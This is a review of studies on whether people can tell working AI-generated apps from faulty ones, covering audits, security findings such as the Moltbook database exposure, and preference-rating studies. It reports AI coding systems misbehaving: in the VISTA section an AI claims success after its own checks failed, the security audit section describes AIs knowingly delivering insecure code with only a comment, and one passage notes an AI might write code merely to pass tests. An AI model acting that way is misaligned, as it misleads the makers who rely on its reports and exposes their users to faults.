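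Which user does best depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. User A wrongly rejects 6 working apps and wrongly trusts 30 faulty ones, while User B wrongly rejects 18 and wrongly trusts 4. B therefore does better unless rejecting a working app is more than about twice as harmful as trusting a faulty one. That might be true for a party-games app, but it is very unlikely for an app that schedules heart medication.

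The share of trusted apps that work also depends on how many apps work overall. If 95 of the 100 apps were correct, A's share would rise from 64% to 96% with the same hit rate and false-trust rate, so a study should report those two rates as well.

Few people will judge 100 apps, so researchers have to combine many people's judgements, and pooling people who differ in caution tends to understate d'. If someone trusts no faulty apps, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count. Correctness is also a matter of degree. An app that passes 19 of 20 tests may be excellent, or useless if the one it fails is whether it sends reminders, so researchers should decide what counts as faulty before they see any trust ratings.

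### An evaluation that could answer the question

Lauer and colleagues argue that automated benchmarks should be paired with human evaluation because benchmarks miss trust and usability. Trust questionnaires also need benchmarks, because they cannot measure whether an app works. An adequate evaluation would use both on the same apps and vary the apps' appearance and correctness independently.

For the reminder app, the researchers would start with one written request and prepare four versions:

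| | Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Polished** | Attractive screens, every reminder arrives | Attractive screens, doses after midnight vanish |
| **Plain** | Basic screens, every reminder arrives | Basic screens, doses after midnight vanish |

They would do the same for perhaps 20 other requests, such as a booking system or a shared budget, and give each participant only one version of each. The faults should include both silent and visible ones and resemble those in real generated apps, because absurd errors would repeat the weakness of the chatbot that said the sky was brown.

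Before anyone builds the apps, a separate group would write functional tests from each request. For the reminder app, these would cover unusual schedules, such as doses after midnight, and access to other patients' records. The tests must stay hidden from the participants and from the AI, which might otherwise write code just to pass them. Running the tests on all four versions would check that the "correct" ones are correct and that the polished and plain versions behave identically, since redesigning a screen can break a button.

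Participants would then use each app for a real task. They might enter a week of tablets from a prescription and watch the week pass on a speeded-up clock. At the end, they could either rely on the app's schedule or pay a small fee to check it by hand. They would lose money if they relied on the app and it failed. Researchers should not tell them to look for faults, since people hunting for errors behave differently from people organising their tablets.

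The researchers would measure trust after participants had seen the app's screens but not used it, and again after the task. Each time, participants would predict how many reminders would arrive and answer a short questionnaire covering both trust and distrust. The first answers would show the effect of the app's appearance, and any later change would show what participants learned from using it. Asking about trust at the start might make people more suspicious, so a comparison group should answer only after the task.

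A study like this could show, for instance, that polish raises reliance on correct apps from 60% to 80% and on faulty ones from 40% to 60%. People would then tell the apps apart about as well as before, with d' going from 0.51 to 0.59, but the number relying on a faulty app would rise by half.

The study would need nearly 400 judgements of each kind of app, if each judgement comes from a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reliance from 60% to 50%. It would also need to include both makers and recipients. Researchers could pair each maker with a stranger who uses the same finished app, but they would then have less control over the app's faults. They would also need to take the same measurements on a sample of unaltered apps, to show how well people judge apps when looks and function may be linked.

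### Why platform averages are not enough

A much easier approach is to compare whole platforms. Ortiz and colleagues' study of three prompt-to-app systems, for example, lets readers compare each system's average trust rating with some average measure of its quality. This can help someone decide which platform to use, but it can't establish whether people trust the apps that work.

Users can have a fair idea of each platform's overall quality without being able to tell which of its apps work. For example, if 80 of 100 apps from one platform work and 50 of 100 from another, users might trust 80 of the first platform's apps and 50 of the second's. Yet the 80 trusted apps might consist of 64 that work and 16 that don't, which is what random choice would produce on average.

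Averages can also hide users' skill at telling working apps from faulty ones. If half of the apps on each of two platforms work and users trust half of the apps on each, the averages are the same whether users trust only the working apps or only the faulty ones.

Having only a few platforms makes this worse. Two unrelated rankings of three platforms will agree completely one time in six. Platforms also differ in reputation, visual style and underlying AI model, so even a strong relationship across many platforms might arise because the companies that produce better code also produce better-looking screens. The father with the reminder app has only that one app to judge, and he can't tell from its platform's average whether it drops the midnight dose.

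## Audits of generated apps: faults the interface does not show

An audit checks finished apps against what they should do, without asking users' opinions. Audits from 2026 describe the kinds of faults in generated apps, some of which are much easier than others to find by clicking through the screens.

### Faults that appear as an app grows

*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks an app's code against rules its maker sets on the screen. Before designing it, the researchers studied how generated apps go wrong. They had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build the same four apps: a schedule for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. They gave each system the same scripted requests in four stages: build the app, add a feature, restructure the app and change a feature. They saved the code after each stage and checked the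 apps by hand against expectations they had written beforehand.

They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system, and sorted them into five categories.

| Category | Example | When a user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-level correctness: the screen doesn't match the data or action behind it | Clicking a thumbnail in the gallery opened a different picture | On the first click |
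| Dropped constraints: a later change removes an earlier rule | A task could jump from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier request had ruled out | Only on trying the forbidden move |
| Missing implied functionality: the screen offers an action that has no effect | Dropping a card on the archive area didn't archive it | On the first attempt |
| Breaking changes: a new feature breaks an old one | Linking task A to B and then A to C produced a chain from A to C to B | On rereading the first link after adding the second |
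| Incomplete persistence: the app fails to save data, or saves the wrong data | The gallery stored favourites by position, so after a reload they pointed to different pictures | After a reload, if the user remembers which pictures they chose |

Anyone using the app will notice some of these faults, such as a thumbnail that opens the wrong picture, and a real maker would probably ask for a repair. The scripted requests did not allow for this, so the apps may have kept faults that a maker would have removed.

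Dropped constraints are harder to notice, because people seldom test whether a program refuses to do something. After a later request allowed several speakers to share a slot, all three systems lost the rule that each speaker could have only one slot. A workshop organiser would discover this only if somebody booked the same speaker twice.

The study doesn't establish how common such faults are, because it covered only 12 builds and counted kinds of failure. It also specified plain JavaScript, while most generated web apps use frameworks such as React. Its most useful finding is probably that in 11 of the 23 failures, a user's action had no effect, or the wrong one, on something the user could observe.

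### A discount that never reaches the total

Vir and colleagues illustrate this structure with an online shop whose maker asked for promotional codes. The AI adds a text box, an "Apply" button and a short function that runs when someone presses the button. Suppose the basket costs £50 and the shopper enters SAVE20, a valid code for 20% off.

| What the code does | Result inside the program | What the shopper sees |
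|---|---|---|
| Reads the text box | SAVE20 | No change |
| Compares the text with the valid code | They match, so the function continues | No change |
| Reads the saved total from the browser's storage | 50 | No change |
| Multiplies it by 0.8 | 40, in a temporary variable | No change |
| Writes a message on the page | No change to any total | "Discount applied!" |
| Ends | The 40 disappears and the saved total is still 50 | The total still reads £50 |

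The function calculates the new total correctly but has no instructions to save or display it. The message still appears because it depends only on whether the code matches.

Shoppers will catch this fault if they compare the total before and after, but they may pay £50 if they read the message and go straight to the payment page.

An incomplete repair could make the fault harder to find. If the AI added only code to save the new total, each press of "Apply" would take another 20% off, unless other code prevented it. A saved total of £50 would fall to £40, then £32, then £25.60. A maker who pressed the button once and reloaded the page would see the right price.

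### Controls in the right place that don't work

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tested on a larger scale whether controls that look right also work. They gave 14 AI coding systems the designs for ten web apps and eight Android apps, with a written description of each. People had marked the interactive controls in the designs and recorded what each should do. An automated test then gave the controls that had a defined action one score from 0 to 1 for placement and another for behaviour.

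On the web apps, the 14 systems averaged 0.64 for placement and 0.54 for behaviour, and 13 of them scored lower on behaviour. The two scales award partial credit differently, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. The rankings also differed, with GPT-6 Astra first for placement but tenth for behaviour.

In an audit of web apps from 12 of the systems, 90.1% of the apps had at least one control that did not respond. This is less serious than it sounds, because the designs contained about 325 marked controls per app and one failure was enough to count an app. An unresponsive button is also one of the easier faults to notice, provided the user presses it.

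Makers may have more trouble with the AI's own reports. In 8.3% of the audited runs, the AI claimed success after one of its checks had failed. On a job-board app, a verification script stopped because a program it needed was missing, but the AI still reported in its closing message that the login and page checks had succeeded. A maker who relies on that message has no reason to test the login.

Across the 14 systems, placement and behaviour scores on the web apps correlate at about 0.72, or 0.56 without the weakest system. Systems that reproduce designs more faithfully also tend to produce more controls that work. This gives some support to the idea that a more capable AI improves both the screens and the code behind them. But the correlation is between averages for whole systems, and the placement score measures faithfulness to a supplied design, not visual polish.

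### Polish without better function

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) compared 90 attempts by AI models to build the same app, a shared board for team reviews, from one detailed specification. A human evaluator checked 14 functions in each attempt, giving three points if a function worked the first time, two if it worked after a single correction, and one if it stayed broken, for a maximum score of 42. An AI model rated screenshots for visual quality from one to five, and the evaluator verified the ratings.

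Some runs also included a design prompt, an instruction to make the interface look modern and polished. This was either a long system prompt from a Google coding agent or Mehta's one-paragraph paraphrase of that prompt's design section. Neither version described any feature of the app.

In the main set of 85 runs, all 45 apps built without a design prompt scored exactly 3.0 for looks. Those built with the long prompt averaged 4.5, and those built with the paragraph averaged 4.7. Functional totals after corrections barely changed, averaging between 40.5 and 42 in every group of Claude Opus runs. The number of apps that worked perfectly on the first try varied more:

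| Model and reasoning effort | No design prompt | Long prompt | One paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Opus 4.7, high | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Opus 4.7, extra high | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Total | 9 of 19 | 4 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Overall, 47% of the plain apps and 25% of the polished ones were perfect on the first try. This gap could be due to chance, and the result was reversed for the older model given the one-paragraph prompt. Polish could plausibly cause faults, however. Dragging cards between columns failed on the first try in 11 of 40 apps with a design prompt and 5 of 45 without one. In one app, the AI traced a broken drag to a decorative blur it had added.

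Mehta also varied reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model deliberates. Excluding apps built with the one-paragraph prompt, Opus 4.7 produced a perfect first version for 5 of 18 apps at high effort and 16 of 18 at extra high. But the plain apps still scored 3.0 for looks.

Appearance is a weak sign of correctness in AI-generated apps. The design prompt changed how the apps looked but did not make them work better. More reasoning effort did make them work better, but a person comparing screenshots could not see the difference.

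The study covers one app, and most scores were close to the maximum, so differences in function are hard to detect. Over half of first-try failures occurred when starting the app on a computer or packaging it for a server, which prompt-to-app systems usually do for the maker. Neither Mehta nor Guo and colleagues measured both polish and function in a sample of real published apps, so we can't estimate from their results how much less likely a plain-looking app is to work.

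### Programs that run and give wrong answers

A wrong number that looks plausible is harder to spot than a drag action that doesn't work. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, tested AI-written scripts for construction safety calculations, such as working out whether a trench needs a shield. An AI wrote 150 requests in the voices of safety managers, foremen and workers, and three models each wrote a script for every request, for a total of 450. The scripts had no user interface, so they were simpler than apps.

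Of the 450 scripts, 384 (85%) ran without crashing, but 174 of those 384 (45%) applied US workplace safety rules incorrectly. The grading guide's example is a scaffold calculator that uses a safety factor of two where the rules require four. For a scaffold that would fail under 4,000 pounds, such a script would give a limit of 2,000 pounds instead of 1,000, and the answer would look ordinary to the user.

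How often a model's scripts ran was a poor guide to their quality. GPT-4o mini's scripts ran most often, at 95%, but 56% of those that ran were wrong. Only 68% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's scripts ran, and 35% of those were wrong.

These rates probably overstate the problem for current apps. The models were small, and much better ones now exist. They were also instructed to fill in realistic values for any missing information, which discouraged clarifying questions. An AI judge graded the scripts, but it agreed closely with two human developers on a sample of 90. The same kind of fault can still occur in any app that calculates something, and many people who want a calculator can't easily check its answers by hand.

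### Security flaws in published apps

A user can check a calculator's answer against another source, but ordinary use gives almost no evidence about an app's security. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. They searched for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project's files and found 74,800 candidates. After removing trivial, oversized and poorly documented projects, they kept those that an AI had started and in which AI had written at least 90% of both the saved changes and the lines of code.

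This left 9,041 applications, about 96% of them web apps. The researchers audited a random 200 of the 984 web apps that were live on the internet.

Four AI audits of each app produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Merging duplicates and removing flaws not introduced by an AI left 2,125. Another AI agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried to build a harmless test attack on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two members of the research team independently reviewed each one and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. To check for missed flaws, two outside researchers audited 20 projects without seeing the results and found nothing new.

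Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, and half of those had six or more. The auditors rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical in severity. The most common type, found in 64% of the apps, was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't. A healthcare provider's live site exposed a large amount of customer information this way.

The audit had no comparison group of apps written by people, so it doesn't show that AI-generated apps are less secure. It also covers only open-source projects, whose makers may be more technical than typical users of prompt-to-app systems. But the confirmation process was strict, and sampling alone is unlikely to make a rare problem appear in nine apps out of ten.

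Of the flaws, 55.5% came from missing safeguards that a secure app needs but the prompt did not mention, such as a server-side check of who is making a request. Another 14.7% came from what Deng and colleagues call demo-oriented design, in which the AI takes an insecure shortcut because it is good enough for a demonstration. One app stored users' secret account tokens in the browser after passing them through a function called "encrypt", which only converted them to Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. A comment in the code marked this as being for a demo, but the app was on the public internet.

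To find out what reduces such flaws, the researchers chose 70 of them and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then had an AI redo the task three times under each of eight set-ups. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the flaw came back.

| Set-up | All 70 flaws | The 14 demo-oriented flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request | 25.7% | 31.0% |
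| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% | 42.9% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| Short request, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Security guidance added to the coding tool | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Short request, plus a request for well-structured code | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Short request, plus an instruction to review the changes | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Long request with technical instructions | 45.7% | 54.8% |

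Saying that the app had to be ready for production cut the flaw rate by more than half, both overall and for demo-oriented flaws. Using the stronger model made no difference overall. It produced demo-oriented flaws in 10 of 42 runs, compared with 13 for the weaker model, a difference too small to mean much.

The long technical request made the apps considerably less secure, apparently because the AI followed it literally and used less of its own judgement. A maker who copies expert-sounding instructions from the internet could therefore end up with a less secure app.

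In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the AI acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often left a warning or a code comment instead of fixing the problem, and a maker who never reads the code won't see the comment.

### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* names its creator as Matt Schlicht, who had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reports what it found there.

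Wiz's researchers visited the site as ordinary users and looked through the JavaScript files that every visitor's browser downloads. Within minutes they found the address of the site's Supabase database and a key for connecting to it.

Supabase designs this kind of key to be public, so finding it did not in itself indicate a fault. Supabase relies on a feature called row-level security to decide which records each person may read or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so the key gave anyone full access.

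The database held 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and 1.5 million tokens that controlled the agents' accounts. A stranger could have used the tokens to post as any agent on the site. Some of the conversations contained keys to other services, including OpenAI's.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's team secured three database tables by 23:29 and four more by 00:13. At 00:31 Wiz found that anyone could still edit posts, and changed one to demonstrate this. The team blocked such edits at 00:44, but six minutes later Wiz found more exposed tables, one of which held the email addresses of 29,631 people who had signed up for a future product. The team made the last fix at 01:00.

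The repair took almost three hours and four rounds of fixes, with security specialists testing the site throughout. After each of the first three rounds, the database was still exposed in ways that ordinary use would not have revealed. The site had these faults despite its popularity. Karpathy, who coined "vibe coding", had publicly marvelled at it, though he was commenting on the agents' behaviour and not the site's security.

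Wiz sells security products and benefits from publicising such cases, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same misconfiguration independently. Wiz's account shows what strangers could have taken, but not whether anyone took it. Other sites have had the same weakness as Moltbook. Deng and colleagues cite an official 2025 vulnerability record for sites generated by Lovable, where inadequate row-level security let attackers read users' data without logging in.

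### Fewer faults, but quieter ones

The failure rate of generated apps depends heavily on which model built them. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 14 models build 32 web apps, each through ten successive requests. An AI agent tested the apps in a browser after every request. The apps did worst on tests of whether new features worked with older ones, which fits the broken links that Vir and colleagues found as their apps grew.

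For four of the models, the researchers also had an AI classify the failed tests by type. Multiplying each model's failure rate by each type's share of its failures gives the following percentages of all tests.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed for any reason | 33.1% | 15.1% | 13.4% | 8.4% |
| Failed because the app crashed or would not build | 4.5% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
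| Failed because a value was wrong | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Fable 5 was the best of the four overall, with about a quarter as many failures as Haiku 4.5. Compared with Opus 4.8, it almost eliminated crashes but produced wrong values about as often. This is only one model, so it may not be a trend. If it is, better models will remove obvious faults faster than those that look like normal operation.

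An audit has no users, so it can't measure how many faults people would notice. If users noticed every crash and one wrong value in five, they would notice 59% of these faults in Haiku 4.5's apps but only 27% in Fable 5's. Fable 5's users would still be better off, because unnoticed wrong values would affect 1.4% of tests, compared with 3.9% for Haiku 4.5. But because they would see very few crashes, they might reasonably conclude that the values on the screen were right too.

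## Rating studies: which generated apps people trust and prefer

Rating studies typically have users try two generated apps and compare them. In most of these studies, users say only which app they prefer, but Ortiz and colleagues also ask which one they trust. The answers can differ because a man may prefer one reminder app for its larger text, yet trust neither to remind him to take his heart tablets.

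### How the raters compared apps

Ortiz and colleagues wrote 96 prompts for apps in healthcare, law, property, finance, government and education. Some were loose descriptions and others were detailed specifications. One prompt asked for a "digital pillbox" for elderly people living alone, and another for a platform for patients with chronic illnesses to log their symptoms and treatments. In September 2025 the researchers gave each prompt once to Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio, with default settings and no follow-up requests. They then moved all 288 apps to the same hosting service.

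Each rater used one app for a small task, such as adding the blood-pressure drug lisinopril for 9:00 AM, and rated how clear the app's purpose was and how easy the task was. The rater then did the same with an app that a different system had built from the same prompt. Finally, the rater saw both apps side by side and said which was more appealing, which had the more appropriate style and which was easier to use. The last question was "Which app did you trust more?" On the five-point scale, three meant no preference.

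The researchers excluded raters who spent less than 12.5 minutes on the survey or completed 20 or more comparisons, and those who gave unexpected answers about Wikipedia's front page and a page that failed to load. According to the table of exclusions, this left 205 of 828 people, although the main text reports only 282 participants.

Those 205 people made 1,986 comparisons, or nearly ten each, in a survey with a 15-minute limit. That allows about 90 seconds per pair for two tasks and eleven questions. Pairs in which an app failed to appear probably took less time, leaving somewhat more for the others.

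In that time, a rater can see whether lisinopril appears in the list, but not whether a reminder arrives at nine the next morning. One of the prompts asked for an app that would send an alert at the exact time the user had chosen and clear all its data when the page reloaded. A rater who only added a medication would have tested neither requirement.

The raters also included people who can read code. Of the 999 who gave demographic details before filtering, 32% worked in software or technology and about 10% described themselves as experts or professional developers. Only eight were 55 or older, although several prompts were for apps that elderly people would use. The researchers did not break down the results by background, so we can't tell whether programmers trusted different apps from everyone else.

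### Which platform's apps raters trusted

The table shows the share of each platform's comparisons in which raters favoured its app. It covers the 1,071 comparisons in which both apps appeared. The last column, calculated from the win rates and the number of comparisons, shows the share in which raters had no preference.

| Question | Firebase Studio | Bolt | Replit | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
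| Trust | 41.2% | 29.2% | 22.7% | 39% |
| Ease of use | 42.5% | 31.7% | 26.0% | 34% |
| Visual appeal | 45.5% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 27% |
| Visual appropriateness | 45.1% | 33.9% | 28.9% | 29% |

Firebase came first on every question, followed by Bolt and then Replit. Raters were less likely to have a preference on trust than on any other question, perhaps because they had little reason after 90 seconds to trust one app more than the other.

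To estimate the strength of each platform, Ortiz and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which treats every comparison as a match in a tournament. If platforms i and j have strengths βᵢ and βⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

The model's strengths for trust were 0.187 for Firebase, −0.018 for Bolt and −0.169 for Replit. These imply a 59% chance that raters trust a Firebase app more than a Replit one, and a 55% chance that they trust it more than a Bolt one. Firebase's lead over Bolt was statistically significant, but raters would still often trust the competing app more.

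Another measure, Cliff's delta, runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither side has an advantage. For trust, Firebase's advantage was about 0.19 over Bolt and 0.20 over Replit, both of which count as small. Bolt's advantage over Replit was 0.11, which counts as negligible.

The ratings that people gave each app immediately after using it told a different story. The researchers analysed these with a mixed-effects model, which separates the influences on a rating:

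rating = overall average + platform + order shown + rater + prompt + random error.

This prevents a harsh rater or a difficult prompt from counting against a platform. On ease of use, Replit scored 3.85 out of five, Bolt 3.81 and Firebase 3.68. Firebase scored lower than Bolt by a statistically significant margin, but the difference between Replit and Bolt was not significant. Clarity scores were almost identical, ranging from 3.92 to 3.96.

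Firebase's apps therefore ranked last on ease when people rated them just after finishing a task, but first when people compared two apps side by side. Raters had used each app before giving either kind of rating, so the paper's suggestion that superficial assessments can hide weaknesses that emerge in more realistic use doesn't explain the reversal well. Seeing two apps side by side may have drawn attention to their appearance, which was Firebase's strength. The reversal may also have occurred because the individual ratings included apps when the app they were paired with had failed to appear, while the comparisons didn't.

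### Whether polish, correctness and trust come apart

Ortiz and colleagues found that the platforms ranked in the same order for trust and visual appeal, although they had assumed that polish, correctness and trust are often misaligned and concluded that there is a persistent gap between polish and functional reliability.

Their main example of a mismatch is Bolt, which they describe as competitive on visual appeal but behind on trust. Bolt did win 36.8% of its comparisons on appeal and only 29.2% on trust. However, every platform won less often on trust, because more of those comparisons were ties. If ties were equally common for all three platforms, we can estimate the win rates with ties excluded:

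| Excluding ties | Firebase Studio | Bolt | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual appeal | 62% | 50% | 39% |
| Trust | 67% | 48% | 37% |

On these estimates, Bolt did almost as well on trust as on looks.

This doesn't prove that looks caused the trust. Raters answered both questions within seconds of each other, so a general liking for one app could have influenced both answers. The researchers did not report how often a rater chose the same app on both questions, which would be more informative than the platform averages.

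People can prefer a text even when they find it less human-like. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 annotators compared AI-written text answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged one kind of AI answer to be less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. Both questions appeared on the same screen, which may have affected the answers, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the annotators' preferences clearly differed from their judgements of human-likeness, so researchers studying trust need to ask about it directly.

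The larger problem with the claimed misalignment is that the app study barely measured correctness. Its automated check only contacted each app's web address and, if the server responded, checked in a browser whether the app showed visible elements or crashed. The abstract mentions "perceived completeness", which would have been somewhat closer to correctness, but neither the list of questions nor the results include it.

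In the automated check, 84% of Firebase's apps loaded, compared with 75% of Replit's and 65% of Bolt's. Raters trusted Bolt's apps more than Replit's, which hints at a mismatch between trust and reliability. The evidence is weak because the trust results include only apps that raters saw on the screen, so an app that never loaded could not lose a comparison on trust.

The researchers dropped 915 of the 1,986 comparisons (46%) because at least one app failed to appear. This is reasonable if the goal is to compare working screens, but it removes the most obvious failures. Some of these failures may have come from moving the apps to a new host, so we can't use them to estimate how often an app would load on its own platform.

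The study did not report whether raters trusted working apps more than broken ones. Researchers could still find out by running functional tests on the apps and comparing the results with the trust ratings. Each app appeared in only about seven of the retained comparisons on average, which is too few to say much about a single app but may be enough when pooled across all of them.

The study's funder, Quome, also has a commercial interest in the subject. All seven authors list an affiliation with the company, which provided the hosting service. The appendix describes how the team deployed "Quome-generated" apps alongside those from the other platforms, but the results don't include any. The omission doesn't obviously favour any of the three platforms, but readers can't see how Quome's apps compared.

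Polish is probably an unreliable sign of correctness, since a design prompt can make apps much more attractive without making them work better. Whether trust tracks correctness is a separate question that we can't answer from this study.

### Looks and function in individual apps

*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both looks and function in the same apps. Seventeen AI models each built one web app for each of 369 real requests, producing 6,273 apps. An AI agent explored each app as a software tester would. When its actions stopped reaching new parts of the code, another AI suggested what else to try.

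AI judges then gave each app separate scores for visual aesthetics, usability and requirement alignment. They based the aesthetics score on up to five screenshots and the usability score on the record of the agent using the app. For requirement alignment, they used a checklist of functions, content and visual requirements drawn from the request.

Aesthetics and usability had a correlation of 0.85 across the 17 models' averages, but only 0.36 across individual apps. The correlation between aesthetics and requirement alignment was similarly weak, at 0.32.

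If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.36 means that the better-looking of two apps is also the more usable one about 62% of the time. It better meets the requirements about 60% of the time. Choosing by looks is only a little better than tossing a coin. These figures may be somewhat too low, because AI judges make mistakes and most apps scored highly on the requirements. The apps also had no back end, so the figures don't cover faults in a server or shared database.

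Looks and function can be closely related when averaged by model (0.85) but only weakly related across individual apps (0.36), which are what people have to judge. This difference helps explain the platform rankings.

### Scores that agree with human votes

Liu and colleagues used votes from an internal copy of Code Arena to check whether their scores matched people's preferences. Code Arena is a public website where people compare two apps that different models built from the same request and vote for the one they prefer. The votes determine how the models rank on a leaderboard.

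The researchers sampled 200 votes, of which 197 involved two valid apps. Six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those they considered careless. The app with the better overall score was also the human choice after this review in 168 of the 197 pairs (85%). Agreement was 74% when the scores were nearly equal and rose as the gap widened. In the 50 pairs with the largest gaps, there was only one disagreement.

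That disagreement involved two Sudoku games. One had a polished, coherent page but crashed when the player started a game. The other looked sparse, but its puzzle worked. The human voter preferred the polished one, and that choice stood after the review. The voter may never have started a game and so missed the fault, or may have seen the crash and decided that the better design mattered more, in which case the vote would be weak evidence about trust.

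One such case in 50 is limited evidence that people seldom choose a clearly worse app, because "worse" here means a lower overall score, and appearance accounts for four-ninths of that score (a third for aesthetics and a ninth for visual requirements). Usability and functional requirements together account for another four-ninths, and content for the remaining ninth.

Agreement with a score that averages aesthetics, usability and requirement alignment doesn't show whether people favour apps that work. Suppose app A is two standard deviations better than app B on aesthetics, but half a standard deviation worse on both usability and requirement alignment. Its average advantage is (2 − 0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.33 standard deviations. A voter who chooses A for its looks therefore agrees with the score, even though B works better.

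If scores are bell-shaped and usability correlates moderately with requirement alignment, a person who voted purely on aesthetics would agree with the overall score about three-quarters of the time. The observed agreement was 85%, so the votes probably reflected more than looks. To show how much more, the researchers would need to report how often voters chose the app with the better functional score, particularly when the other app looked better.

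The benchmark includes "emotion and trust" as one of its seven aspects of visual aesthetics. AI judges assess it from screenshots, with instructions not to infer failures they haven't observed. It therefore measures something like how trustworthy an app looks, rather than whether users trust it.

The benchmark's ranking of the 17 models also closely matched their ranking on Code Arena in September 2026, with a correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the automated score can substitute for a preference leaderboard when comparing models.

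Preferences can also differ greatly when recorded error rates do not. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system that answers questions with interactive web pages. Raters preferred its pages to ordinary formatted text in 83% of comparisons. The paper also compared versions of the system based on five Gemini models. On a set of information-seeking questions, no version had an output error rate above 1%, but their preference scores ranged from 1,243 to 1,739 on the scale used to rate chess players. That gap implies that raters would prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest-scoring one about 95% of the time.

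The raters evidently responded to something other than the errors Google counted, perhaps the design, the content, or faults the count missed. Google was testing its own system. It did not ask whether people trusted the pages or check whether the pages they preferred were more accurate.

### What running an app adds to a judgement

Most people learn more from running a program than from looking at its code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that wrote code for an image gallery. The code looked reasonable in both versions, but only one produced a good, working grid of pictures when run. The researchers built a website that ran code from two anonymous models so that visitors could use the results and say which was better.

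In 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions, visitors interacted with the program for 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% of sessions lasted more than two minutes. In apps built with React, they clicked about six times on average. If one control in ten didn't work, a person who tried six at random would have a 53% chance of finding no fault.

In one recorded session, for example, a user asked for an event planner and checked whether its form would accept a date, a time, a video link and a placeholder name. The user then called the design boring and asked for more emojis and colour. After the AI made these changes, the user created another event with a fuller description and checked that it appeared in the list. The user tested the main function twice, but did not test cases such as two guests replying at once.

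Experts who inspected the apps for longer agreed with most of the votes cast by ordinary visitors. Two experienced programmers judged 470 pairs again, with up to ten minutes for each and instructions to run everything and use it carefully. They agreed with the original votes in 80% and 86% of cases, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%).

This is encouraging for anyone who uses quick votes to measure preference. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because the experts also gave preferences and did not run a fixed set of tests. The voters also weren't typical app users, since the researchers advertised the site in open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience to vote.

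*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found much lower agreement when two experts re-examined votes from WebDev Arena, another site that compares AI-built web pages. After using the running pages for 100 pairs, the experts agreed with the original votes in only 53% of cases, or 77% without ties. They agreed with each other in 65% of cases, or 91% without ties. Agreement may have been higher for BigCodeArena because its votes came from conversations with at least two requests, and those voters may have taken more care.

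The researchers then gave experts a checklist of yes-or-no tests for each request, covering the page's purpose, appearance and behaviour. In a trial on 50 pairs, agreement between experts rose to 92%, including ties. Some increase was inevitable because both experts used the same checklist, and agreement doesn't prove that they were right. But the increase suggests that many of their earlier disagreements arose because the question was vague. Raters asked "Which is better?" must each decide how much a broken button matters compared with an ugly page. "Which app did you trust more?" is similarly vague because it doesn't specify what the rater would be trusting the app to do.

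A user who has seen only an app's opening screen lacks much of the information that experts use. Li and colleagues tested this indirectly by asking AI judges to predict the experts' choices. The table shows how often two of these judges predicted correctly when ties were allowed as an answer.

| What the AI judge received | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening screenshot | 61% | 59% |
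| Code | 70% | 68% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

Adding the screenshot to the code made almost no difference for GPT-4.1. But in the BigCodeArena study, 13 of 15 AI judges predicted human votes better when they received the code and the results of running it, such as screenshots and error messages, than when they received the code alone. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. The improvement was greatest for diagrams and games, where much of the result is visible.

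These experiments tested AI judges, so they don't show how much running an app improves a person's judgement. The BigCodeArena votes came from people who had seen the programs running, so the screenshots may have helped the AI judges just by showing them what those people saw.

A third test came closer to measuring correctness. WebDevJudge used 502 checks of whether a given task was possible on a web page, each with a known answer. GPT-4.1 read only the code, while another AI, UI-TARS-1.5, operated the page. GPT-4.1's "possible" verdicts were correct 72% of the time, compared with 82% for UI-TARS. But GPT-4.1 identified 90% of the possible tasks and UI-TARS only 70%, because UI-TARS sometimes failed to operate a page that worked.

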